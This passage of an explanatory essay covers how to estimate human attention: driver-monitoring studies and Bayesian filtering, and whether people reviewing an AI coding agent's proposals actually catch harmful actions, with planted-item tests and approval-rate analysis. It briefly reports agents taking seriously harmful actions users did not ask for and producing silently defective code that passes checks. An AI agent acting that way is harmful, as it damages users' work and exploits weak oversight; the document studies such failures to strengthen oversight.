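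Even so, it may not carry over to new drivers. There are 18 clips per driver on average, so a random split puts the same people in the training and test data, and Rezaei and Azarmi don't describe keeping them apart. A network can then score better by recognising how a particular person sits when reading a tablet. The problem is common. For example, *C-DIRA* (2025) presents a program that sorts photographs of drivers into ten behaviours. In its main test, the same drivers may appear in both the training and test data, though a further test tries to simulate unfamiliar drivers.

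### Adding the pulse and the skin

A camera records only the driver's visible appearance and behaviour. Heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, provide some evidence of stress and mental effort. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) combines both measures with data from eye-tracking glasses. It uses the ten seconds before a takeover request to predict whether the driver will take over, how long this will take, and how well the driver will then steer round an obstacle. Calinescu and colleagues later used this predictor in their control loop.

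Twenty people aged 18 to 30 sat at a desk with a game steering wheel and a 30-inch monitor. They talked, used their phones, read or did arithmetic while the simulated car drove. Each faced 45 events: 18 with a correct alarm, 9 with a hazard but no alarm, and 18 with a false alarm. The labels were outcomes, such as whether the participant pressed two buttons to take control. After excluding three people with missing data, the researchers report accuracies of 96 per cent for intention, 93 per cent for time and 83 per cent for quality. The F1 scores are lower, at 0.93, 0.87 and 0.78. F1 combines how many cases of a class the program finds with how often it is right when it reports that class.

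DeepTake is more relevant to safety than a gaze detector because its labels record outcomes, but the experiment made its task easier than it would be in a real car. The program was given answers to questionnaires about stress and workload, as well as the type of side task, which a real car would have to detect. Its "medium" class covers takeover times from 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, and a car at 70 km/h travels 68 metres in that 3.5-second difference. When the researchers divided takeover time into five classes instead of three, accuracy fell to 77 per cent. The roughly two million observations they mention are sensor readings from only 765 events. They describe both a random division of the data and a cross-validation that kept each person's data on one side of the split, but don't make clear which figures come from which. The headline results may therefore overstate how well the program would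 work for a new driver.

Calinescu and colleagues consider these accuracies sufficient because the cars they have in mind can stop safely by themselves. This seems reasonable at level 3 or 4, where a wrong prediction mostly leads to an unnecessary stop or a late request, but at level 2 nothing else catches the fault. They also plan to lower their estimate of attentiveness whenever the sensor readings fall in a range where mathematical checks have not shown the network to be robust, which is a sensible way to treat unfamiliar data.

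### Real roads and unfamiliar drivers

Models that judge attention from body sensors do much worse on people they were not trained on. For *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026), Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues put wristbands on four men supervising a level 2 car on public highways. The wristbands measured pulse, sweating, skin temperature and movement, and a neural network sorted 30-second windows into four levels of awareness. The network averaged 92.7 per cent accuracy when trained and tested on the same man, but 54 per cent when trained on three of the men and tested on the fourth. Guessing among four levels would be expected to give 25 per cent.

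The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the higher figure is inflated. A new window started every 3 seconds, so neighbouring windows share 27 of their 30 seconds. The researchers randomly assigned 70 per cent of the windows to training, so about 91 per cent of test windows had an immediate neighbour in the training set. Each man also took part in only one session, and skin temperature drifts slowly, so the network could have been partly detecting how far into the session he was rather than how aware he was. A fair test of a personal model would use data from a different day than the training data. The 54 per cent figure avoids the overlap, but four people are far too few to show how well a general model could do with more training data.

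In *TriDrive*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger group of 162 people over 197 hours of ordinary driving. They used 96 drivers for training, 17 for tuning and 49 for testing. Their warning program combines the driver's movements with speed, distance to the vehicle ahead and other features of the road. The combination matters because a driver who glances at a phone at a red light may not need a warning until the light turns green.

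The researchers scored TriDrive by AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment that needs a warning than to one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. TriDrive scored 0.725 on human-labelled moments of manual driving, while a comparison program trained to imitate the warnings of the open-source driving software openpilot scored 0.563. TriDrive is clearly better, but it ranks more than a quarter of such pairs wrongly, and manual driving may differ from supervision.

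Fourteen people then drove their own cars with both TriDrive and openpilot's monitor. They rated TriDrive's warnings 1.79 points more appropriate and 2.67 points more timely than openpilot's, but also more annoying. These ratings can't show that the warnings caught more inattention. Still, the program ran in real vehicles and updated five times a second, which is a harder test than most estimators have faced.

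### What a single reading is worth

Suppose a classifier outputs either "on" or "off". It outputs "on" 90 per cent of the time when the driver is attentive and 20 per cent of the time when the driver is inattentive. The 20 per cent is its rate of false reassurance. To work out how far to trust a single reading, a designer also needs to know how often the driver is attentive overall.

Take 300 moments from a driver who is attentive two thirds of the time. The classifier reports "on" in 180 of the 200 attentive moments and 20 of the 100 inattentive ones. So 180 of the 200 "on" readings are correct, and an "on" raises the belief that the driver is attentive from 0.67 to 0.90. It reports "off" in 20 attentive moments and 80 inattentive ones, so an "off" lowers the belief to 0.20. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

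odds of attentive after the reading = odds before × P(reading, given attentive) / P(reading, given inattentive)

The odds start at 2 to 1. An "on" reading multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, to give 9 to 1. An "off" reading multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, to give 1 to 4. Repeating the multiplication for every camera frame would be a mistake, because neighbouring frames share errors and the driver's state can change between readings.

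If a driver is inattentive only 5 per cent of the time, then in 1,000 moments the same classifier outputs "off" for 95 of the 950 attentive ones and 40 of the 50 inattentive ones. About 70 per cent of the "off" readings are therefore false alarms.

| | Inattentive a third of the time | Inattentive 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after "on" | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Belief after "off" | 0.20 | 0.70 |
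| Accuracy of the classifier | 87% | 90% |
| Accuracy of always answering "on" | 67% | 95% |

For the second driver, a program that always answers "on" would be more accurate than the classifier, but it would miss all 50 inattentive moments, while the classifier misses 10. Developers should therefore report the two error rates separately, measured on drivers who weren't in the training data, and say how common inattention was in the test. Experiments with phones and tablets contain far more inattention than most motorway journeys, so a trial can make an "off" answer look much more reliable than it will be on the road.

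### Calibration and the choice of threshold

Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 before they convert it to "on" or "off". That score can be used as the belief *b* only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that drivers are attentive in about 90 per cent of the moments it scores 0.9, and likewise for other scores. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration, because it measures only how well the scores rank attentive moments above inattentive ones. Halving every score would leave TriDrive's AUROC unchanged at 0.725, but would make calibrated scores wrong as probabilities.

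A developer can stage faults to check whether the classifier's scores match how often drivers catch them. Suppose new drivers catch only 75 per cent of the faults staged when their score is about 0.9. For the car with 10 faults per 1,000 hours, a score of 0.9 implies 1 uncorrected fault in that time, but the true figure is 2.5. The developer can correct this by fitting a curve that maps 0.9 to 0.75 on one set of drivers and checking it on another.

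Balancing the training data is a common cause of poor calibration. Rezaei and Azarmi trained on almost equal numbers of ready and not-ready videos, and Pakdamanian and colleagues added synthetic examples of the rarer outcomes. When a model is trained on balanced data, a score of 0.5 means that the signals fit both states equally well. If drivers are attentive 95 per cent of the time, the probability that a driver with that score is attentive is 0.95. A designer can make this correction with Bayes' rule, provided that attentive and inattentive drivers produce the same signals in use as they did in the training data.

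The threshold for reporting "on" is chosen separately, and making it stricter reduces false reassurance but increases false alarms. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts false reassurance from 20 to 5 per cent of inattentive moments but raises false alarms from 10 to 40 per cent of attentive ones. For the driver who is inattentive 5 per cent of the time, missed inattentive moments fall from 10 to 2.5 per 1,000 and false alarms rise from 95 to 380, which is 38 extra false alarms for each extra detection. This may be acceptable if an "off" reading only makes the car leave a slightly larger gap, but not if it sounds a buzzer.

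A program can also decline to answer. Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, used video, heart rate and skin conductance to classify the demand on a driver as low or high. A second program estimated whether each answer was likely to be right and withheld the doubtful ones. The rate at which the system wrongly reported low demand fell from 17.4 per cent to about 5 per cent. Each withheld answer triggers a precautionary intervention, however, so the improvement comes partly from intervening more often. Qiu and colleagues also found that thresholds chosen on one set of data drifted when they tested the groups on which the system did worst, so a threshold that is right on average may be wrong for those drivers.

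### Looking ahead and thinking about something else

A driver who is planning dinner or replaying an argument may sit upright, face the road and blink normally, so nearly all the camera measurements indicate attention. The driver may still check the mirrors less often or look over a narrower area, but an attentive driver on an empty road may also look straight ahead for a long time.

Body sensors are of limited help in judging attention. Qiu and colleagues argue that they can reveal demand that doesn't show in the face or posture, and their program combining sensors with video did better than video alone. But a driver's heart can race because of an argument or because a lorry is drifting into the lane, and a wristband's readings may be much the same in both cases. A relaxed daydream may not affect the readings at all.

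Suppose a driver's eyes are on the road in half of their inattentive moments, and that in those moments the classifier with error rates of 10 and 20 per cent reports "on" 90 per cent of the time, as it does for an attentive driver. Its rate of false reassurance then rises from 20 per cent to 55 per cent, the average of 20 and 90. If the driver is attentive two thirds of the time, an "on" raises the estimated probability of attention from 0.67 to 0.77, instead of to 0.90. Developers who test only with phones and tablets, which draw the eyes off the road, will measure the 20 per cent rate and miss the increase.

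A better camera won't help if attentive and inattentive drivers look the same. The designer can limit how high an "on" reading may raise the belief that the driver is paying attention, or look for evidence in what the driver does, such as how they respond to a small event on the road.

### Privacy

Monitoring attention means filming a person in a private space, often for hours, and body sensors may reveal illness or stress unrelated to driving. Removing names isn't enough to anonymise the data. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues kept their raw recordings private because they couldn't fully anonymise them without damaging them. Their results also suggest that a system may work better if it learns each driver's normal signals, but such a system has to keep a record of them.

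Most of this data never needs to leave the car. The reliance decision uses only the current belief about the driver's attention, so the software can process each image on board and delete it within seconds. Rezaei and Azarmi mention federated learning, in which each car trains on its own recordings and sends the developer changes to the model instead of video. The developer then holds less data, but the changes can still reveal something about the driver, and the developer loses the footage that would show why an estimator failed. For testing, recruiting volunteers who agree to have their recordings kept is probably better than collecting video from every customer.

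## Judging attention from how people review an AI agent's work

When a person reviews an AI agent's proposals, the attention estimator usually has to work from a log instead of a camera. The log contains plenty of data because the reviewer makes a decision on every item, sometimes hundreds in a day. But nearly every signal in it has both an innocent explanation and a worrying one.

### What the log records

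Review time is informative only when the system compares it with the length of the item. If someone reads 250 words a minute, a 500-word plan takes two minutes, so an approval after ten seconds means they didn't read it all in that time. They may have stopped paying attention, they may have read the plan while the agent was writing it, or they may be an expert who has approved fifty similar plans and goes straight to the line that varies. Long reviews are ambiguous too, because the reviewer could be reading closely or away from the screen.

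Length is also a poor guide to how much time an item needs. A one-character change can be harder to judge than 400 lines of automatically generated code. It is probably better to compare the time a person spent on a review with their usual time on similar items.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes two time-based signs that review is weakening: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and review time doesn't increase as the agent's actions become more complex. Both are reasonable grounds for a closer look, but reviewers also get faster as they learn the job, and an agent that explains its complex actions well may reduce the time needed to review them.

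Another suggested measure is whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. A reviewer who approves a database deletion without opening anything may be approving requests without thinking, or may already know the database from working on it all morning. Reviewers who never opened a file probably don't know what the agent changed in it, but if they did open it, the log shows only that it was on the screen.

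Rejections and edits are harder to interpret. A falling rejection rate may mean that the reviewer is giving in to the agent, or that the agent has improved. A reviewer who makes many edits is working on the text, but may be renaming variables without checking the logic.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test any of these signs. For changes in review time and rejections, they cite earlier research on AI-assisted decisions and on clinicians' responses to repeated alerts. Tracking requests for information is their own proposal.

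### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether signals like these match how well people catch an agent's mistakes. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. Some said they deliberately checked less when little depended on the result, which is another reason a quick approval may not mean inattention. Others didn't realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong.

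In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks. For each task, a coding agent wrote a function directly into the file, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it on examples and question the agent. The function had to pass a set of automatic checks before the participant could submit it. Two of the six functions were correct. Two had a visible failure, so they failed the checks, and a comment exposed the problem. The other two had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

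The researchers measured oversight in three ways. *Perceived oversight* is the participant's own rating, from 1 to 5, of how confident they were in the result and how thoroughly they checked it. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did to check the work, such as rereading the requirements or running tests. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the silent defect. It is an outcome label, like those driving researchers get by staging faults.

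Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (1–5) | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 | 7.3 |
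| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Tags | Separates "HIIT" from "hiit" again after merging them | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 | 6.1 |

With about 12 people per task, the individual percentages are rough, but the gap between Conflicts and Billing is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants' confidence barely changed across the tasks. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would often have given false reassurance.

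Activity was almost as uninformative. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work. In 40, the participant examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of those 35 cases, the participant didn't realise what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Participants fixed the defect in the remaining 26, and in two other cases they fixed it by other routes.

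In billing, the easiest task, a participant could test the function without finding its defect. The agent's code treated a refund as a cancelled charge and ignored it. A participant who tested only whether cancelled charges stay out of the total would get the right answer. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund exposes the mistake, because the balance should be zero.

Knowing that a participant did some extra checking therefore raises the probability that they fixed the defect from 39 to only 43 per cent (28 of 65). Knowing that they examined a risk specific to the task raises it to 65 per cent (26 of 40). But the second signal is much harder to collect. The researchers had to classify messages and tests by hand, and two coders agreed on 75 per cent of a sample. The researchers also knew what the defect was, which a live system would not.

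Halfway through the session, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent, while the share of cases with extra checking barely changed, from 92 to 91 per cent. A monitor that only counted checks would have missed this improvement. The feedback or practice may have helped, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

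Time was a better signal. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the defect after finding it, so time probably predicts a catch less well than these averages suggest. Raw times also can't be compared across tasks. Participants spent the least time on Billing, where they caught the most defects, and two and a half minutes longer on Conflicts, where they caught the fewest.

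Participants who fixed the defect spent 62 per cent of the time not typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it. Keystroke rate and cursor movement did not differ between the two groups. A monitor that treated typing as engagement would have given lower scores to the people who were probably reading, although people also stop typing when they are waiting for the agent or looking at a phone.

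Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat informative when compared within the same person. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. However, they gave the rating at the end of the task, so finding the bug may have made them feel more thorough.

A reviewer who misses a defect may still be paying attention. A beginner can study a function closely and not know what to test. The six self-described beginners fixed 17 per cent of their silent defects, while the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

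The experiment is also weak evidence that attention can fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

These were short laboratory tasks with planted defects, and one participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. People may check more carefully when they will have to deal with any defects later, or less carefully when they have far more code to review.

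### Gaze on the screen

Dissanayake and colleagues also gave participants eye-tracking glasses and a watch that measured heart rate and breathing. None of the watch's measurements reliably separated caught defects from missed ones. The eye-tracking results conflicted. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants made 147 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) a minute when they fixed the defect and 167 when they didn't. But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another made about 7 more fixations a minute on the task where they caught it.

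An estimator trained on the whole group would therefore have associated fewer fixations with better review, which was wrong for the average person in that comparison. After the researchers controlled for time on task and other factors, the within-person relationship was too uncertain to rule out no effect. This is a good reason not to set one gaze threshold for everyone.

Gaze may be more useful where the overseer has to react quickly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*RelEYEance*, 2025) recorded people's eye movements while they monitored drones with help from an AI, and built a model that estimates how much a person is relying on the AI as they work. They argue that outcomes alone may not show whether someone verified the AI's message. If the message is correct, accepting it unread gives the same result as checking it, and only eye movements might distinguish the two. But a long look at the AI's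 suggestion could mean the person is testing it or just taking it in, and a short look could come from an expert who needs only a glance.

A related design tracks which facts the overseer has seen. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person watching four drones, each with eight readings such as battery level and rotor function. The program stores the value the person last looked at for each reading. It adds up the differences between those values and the current ones, weighting a rotor reading 100 times as heavily as the distance to the drone's destination. The program uses the total, an estimate of how out of date the person's knowledge is, to decide what to highlight.

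Klößner and colleagues have so far tested the program only with simulated users. It assumes that a person knows whatever they have looked at, which is unsafe because the radiologists looked straight at the gorilla and didn't report it. It is safer to infer that someone who hasn't looked at a reading since it changed probably doesn't know the new value. A tool for reviewing an agent's work could do this without an eye tracker, by listing the files that the agent has changed since the reviewer last opened them.

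### What an approval rate can show

Approval rates are the easiest figure to collect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic used these figures to argue for replacing most permission requests with an automatic classifier, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

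Between the two posts, rejections fell from 7 to 3 in every 100 requests. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of requests may also have changed, since many users switch some of them off. In the later post, Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. If they mostly switched off requests for safe commands, the remaining requests needed more scrutiny, which makes the 97 per cent approval rate more worrying. The rate describes only the remaining, more careful users if the least careful ones switched everything off.

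The approval rate depends on three quantities:

approval rate = 1 − *q* × *c* − (1 − *q*) × *f*

Here *q* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the catch probability, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer rejects. One equation can't determine all three, but it does limit *c*. If the reviewer rejects 3 per cent of requests, the harmful requests they catch are at most 3 per cent of the total, so *c* is at most 0.03/*q*. The reviewer could be catching every harmful request if 1 per cent of requests are harmful, but at most 30 per cent of them if 10 per cent are. Anthropic doesn't report *q*, though it says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

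Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they are willing to refuse it. But they often reject a plan only because they want the work done differently. They reject permission requests less often, which is some evidence that they approve those requests out of habit, but it doesn't show how many harmful commands they let through.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

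Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 requests and approve 95 per cent of them. Their agents differ in quality, so 5 per cent of the requests reviewer A sees are harmful, compared with 15 per cent of those reviewer B sees.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 50 | 150 |
| Harmful requests rejected | 45 | 45 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 5 | 5 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
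| Catch probability | 90% | 30% |
| Harmful requests approved | 5 | 105 |

Reviewer B approves 21 times as many harmful requests as reviewer A, but the approval rate doesn't show this. If the developer knew that 15 per cent of B's requests were harmful, the limit above would show that B catches at most a third of them. But knowing that 5 per cent of A's requests were harmful would not show that A reviews carefully, because someone who rejected 50 requests at random would have the same approval rate and catch only about 5 per cent of the harmful ones.

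Now the developer plants 20 requests it knows are harmful in each reviewer's queue, and makes sure that approving them has no effect. If both reviewers perform as before, A rejects 18 and B rejects 6. The 95 per cent intervals for their catch probabilities are roughly 70 to 97 per cent and 15 to 52 per cent, so 20 items are enough to tell these two apart. It would take many more items to distinguish reviewers whose catch probabilities were closer.

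Anthropic ran a large version of this test in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with.

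If real users caught dangerous commands at that rate, and 1 per cent of requests were dangerous, they would correctly reject only 0.14 per cent of all requests. They reject 3 per cent in total, so more than 95 per cent of their rejections would be of harmless commands. A reviewer's rejections would then be very weak evidence of whether they notice danger.

The 13.6 per cent figure may understate how careful people are with their own projects. The testers were working in a study environment, and some may have approved a destructive command because nothing there was worth protecting. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The figure is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command, but weaker evidence of how often they do so when their own files are at risk.

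Results on planted items also depend on which items the developer chooses. If the people in the Python experiment had seen only defects like the one in Billing, they would have caught about 75 per cent of them. With only defects like the one in Conflicts, they would have caught about 8 per cent. A developer who plants obvious mistakes will overestimate how well reviewers catch subtle ones. Recording catches separately for each kind of mistake helps avoid this.

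Past decisions can supply more realistic test items than planted errors because their faults are real, though each item takes more work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends both planting known-bad outputs and re-examining old cases. To re-examine an old case, someone with plenty of time works out the right answer, and the organisation compares it with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

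Incident counts can't replace either method. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found that 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for. Reviewers evidently let some harmful actions through, but the figure doesn't include the harmful proposals they stopped, so it can't be used to calculate how likely reviewers are to catch a harmful proposal.

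Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge reviewers' performance. They also warn that people adapt to whatever the employer measures. A reviewer who knows that approvals under 30 seconds count against them can leave the window open for 30 seconds before approving. Planted items are harder to cheat on, but a reviewer can pass every one by rejecting everything, so the developer also has to count rejections of harmless requests.

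## Tracking attention over time as a hidden state

A driver who was watching the road or sleeping ten seconds ago is probably still doing so. An estimator that uses only the current reading ignores this. Including earlier readings requires a model of how attention changes over time, and the standard choice is a hidden Markov model.

### The hidden Markov model

In this model, the driver is always in one of a few states that the system can't observe, here attentive or inattentive. At each time step, the driver stays in the same state or switches to the other with a known probability. The sensor then produces a reading whose probability depends on the driver's current state.

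The classifier from the earlier example outputs "on" for 90 per cent of attentive moments and 20 per cent of inattentive ones. Suppose it gives one reading every 10 seconds, and that between readings an attentive driver has a 5 per cent chance of lapsing and an inattentive driver has a 10 per cent chance of recovering. Attentive spells then last 200 seconds on average and inattentive spells 100 seconds, so the driver is attentive two thirds of the time.

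"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one. In the model, a driver who glanced away a moment ago therefore has the same 10 per cent chance of recovering by the next reading as one who has slept for five minutes. If this is too crude, a designer can split "inattentive" into distracted and drowsy states with different recovery probabilities, or use a semi-Markov model, which describes directly how long each state lasts. *A Bayesian Hidden Semi-Markov Model with Covariate-Dependent State Duration Parameters* (2020) develops one for wearable sensors, in which the durations depend on other measurements. Given the vigilance decrement, it would also make sense to raise the lapse probability from 5 per cent over the first half hour of a journey.

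### Updating the belief

The system updates its belief *b* in two steps. It first allows for the chance that the driver's state has changed since the last reading:

predicted belief = (1 − lapse probability) × *b* + recovery probability × (1 − *b*)

The first term covers a driver who was attentive and has stayed so, and the second covers one who was inattentive and has recovered. With the probabilities above, the predicted belief is 0.10 + 0.85*b*. The system then applies Bayes' rule to the new reading, as it would for a single reading, but starts from the predicted belief *p*:

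new belief = *p* × P(reading, given attentive) / [*p* × P(reading, given attentive) + (1 − *p*) × P(reading, given inattentive)]

Engineers call a program that repeats these two steps a filter. Here is what it does with five readings, starting from a belief of 0.67:

| Reading | Predicted belief | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| "off" | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| "off" | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| "on" | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| "on" | 0.46 | 0.79 |
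| "on" | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The first "on" brings the belief back only to 0.42, because an inattentive driver also produces an "on" one time in five and the two readings before it both pointed to inattention. If the designer left out the prediction step and treated the driver's state as fixed, the same three readings would give 0.12. Old readings would then count as much as new ones, so looking away early in a journey would still lower the belief long afterwards.

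The belief that the driver is attentive also levels off at 0.985, however many "on" readings arrive in a row, because the driver may have lapsed since the last one. If the driver then lapses and the classifier correctly outputs "off", the belief falls only to 0.65. A second "off" lowers it to 0.19, but that reading comes 10 seconds later, by which time a car at 100 km/h has travelled 278 metres. A filter this slow can show that a driver has stopped supervising, but it can't replace a quick check for eyes that leave the road.

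### Readings that share a fault

A designer can try to speed up the filter by reading the camera more often. Shrinking the lapse and recovery probabilities to match is easy (for one reading a second they would be about 0.5 and 1.1 per cent). It is harder to deal with the dependence between neighbouring camera frames, because a hidden Markov model treats readings as independent once the state is known. If a reflection on the driver's glasses makes closed eyes look open in one frame, the frame a tenth of a second later will contain the same reflection.

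Suppose ten frames within one second all give "on". If the filter counts them as independent, it multiplies the odds of attention by 4.5 ten times, which takes them from 2 to 1 to about 7 million to 1. If all ten frames share whatever fault the first one has, they give no more information than one reading, so the right odds are 9 to 1 and the chance of inattention is 10 per cent rather than almost zero.

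Wegmann and Gillick (2010), in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, measured how much the same assumption harms speech recognition, where frames are a hundredth of a second apart. In about an hour of recorded speech, they replaced each frame with one drawn at random from those the model had assigned to the same hidden state. This preserved the sequence of states and the kind of frames in each, but neighbouring frames no longer came from the same moment. The share of words recognised wrongly fell from 18 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The recogniser was deliberately simple, and the ratio may well differ for a driver camera, but the experiment isolates the assumption unusually well because almost nothing else changed.

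In the same experiments, Wegmann and Gillick also tried keeping the first real frame in each stretch of constant state and replacing only the frames after it. The error rate was 5.7 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent when they replaced the first frames as well. Although these first frames were on average 3.4 frames apart and belonged to different states, they still had enough in common to cause most of the remaining errors. Spacing readings out therefore helps only if the gap is longer than the fault lasts. One reading every 10 seconds deals with a blink or a passing shadow, but not with sunglasses that the driver wears for an hour.

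*Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) describes the same problem in tracking animals. An animal's step length depends on its previous step as well as on what it is doing, and this matters more at finer time resolutions.

The simplest remedy is to use fewer readings. *A Bayesian Hidden Semi-Markov Model with Covariate-Dependent State Duration Parameters* does this by fitting its model to a new random subset of the data at each iteration. A live filter could combine the readings in each 10-second window into one.

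Speech engineers more often keep every frame and give each one less weight. Wegmann and Gillick explain that adding many dependent sound scores creates false certainty, which recognisers offset by giving more weight to the score for how plausible a sentence is. A driver camera system can do the equivalent by raising each frame's multiplier to a power below 1. If ten frames share one fault and each has a multiplier of 4.5, a power of one tenth makes their combined multiplier 4.5 instead of 4.5¹⁰. A developer can tune the power on new drivers until the system's probabilities are calibrated.

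A more exact method lets each reading depend on the previous reading as well as on the state. *A Bayesian Network View on Acoustic Model-Based Techniques for Robust Speech Recognition* (2013) calls this a conditional, or autoregressive, hidden Markov model. Suppose an "on" frame follows another "on" 98 per cent of the time for an attentive driver and 95 per cent of the time for an inattentive one. The second "on" then multiplies the odds that the driver is attentive by only 1.03. If the overall rates of "on" stay at 90 and 20 per cent, a switch from "off" to "on" multiplies those odds by about 14, so a change in the readings is far more informative than a repeat. But this method requires the developer to estimate more probabilities.

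None of these methods fully handles a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else, because the cause of the wrong readings can last as long as the lapse. The designer can add a third state for this kind of daydreaming. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of all inattentive time is daydreaming, which the classifier can't distinguish from attention. If a driver enters the two inattentive states equally often and recovers from each at the usual 10 per cent, the belief in attention peaks at 0.79 after three "on" readings and then settles at about 0.76, however many more arrive. The two-state filter would have reached 0.985. The lower figure is the correct one if the designer has the share of daydreaming right, but a camera can't measure that share.

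### When the camera can't see the driver

If a cup or a raised hand blocks the camera, the filter has no reading to apply and can only repeat the prediction step. Each repetition moves the belief 15 per cent of the way towards 0.67, the driver's long-run average:

belief after *n* steps without a reading = 0.67 + (starting belief − 0.67) × 0.85^*n*

Suppose the camera stops giving readings just after the second "off" in the table, when the belief is 0.04. The belief rises to 0.43 after one minute without a reading, 0.58 after two minutes and 0.66 after five, even though the system has received no sign that the driver recovered. It would rise the same way if the driver had fallen asleep with a hand over the lens.

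The calculation is correct provided the chance of losing a reading doesn't depend on the driver's state, a condition Speekenbrink and Visser (2021) derive formally in *Ignorable and non-ignorable missing data in hidden Markov models*. A missing reading is then equally likely under both states, so its multiplier is 1 and only the prediction step changes the belief. That condition often fails for a driver camera, because the software loses the face when the driver turns round to the back seat or slumps out of view.

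Their remedy is to treat "missing" as another reading, with its own probability in each state. Suppose the camera loses the face in 2 per cent of attentive moments and 10 per cent of inattentive ones. A missing reading then multiplies the odds of attention by 0.2, so a belief of 0.67 falls to 0.29 instead of staying the same. For the same reason, seeing the face becomes slight evidence of attention, which raises the multiplier for an "on" reading from 4.5 to 4.9.

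Speekenbrink and Visser tested the idea on simulated data with three hidden states, in which readings went missing 5, 25 or 50 per cent of the time depending on the state. A model that treated the gaps as uninformative identified the hidden state correctly in 53 per cent of steps, and one that used them as evidence did so in 63 per cent. When gaps were equally common in every state, using them as evidence did almost no harm. The researchers started the fitting procedure from the true parameter values, which a developer with real drivers couldn't do, so improvements on real data may be less reliable.

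They also found that the remedy can backfire. If gaps depend on the time and not on the state, a model that allows only for the state gives biased results. For example, low sun could blind the camera every evening, and the filter's estimate of attention would wrongly fall at sunset. Including the other cause in the model addresses this bias. *Bayesian Nonhomogeneous hidden Markov models to leverage routine in physical activity monitoring* (2025) works out, for activity trackers, when the analyst can safely ignore the gaps because the model includes the recorded circumstances that account for them. For a car, these might be the angle of the sun and whether the driver is wearing sunglasses.

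Designers should also measure whether missing data suggests attention or inattention before they build either assumption into the model. In *State-Dependent Missingness in Hidden Markov Models*, Speekenbrink and Visser (2025) applied their method to a trial of schizophrenia drugs with 437 patients and found that those with milder symptoms were more likely to drop out. Someone who assumed that the sickest patients leave would have got the direction wrong. Similarly, a driver holding the top of the wheel may block the camera with an arm while still watching the road.

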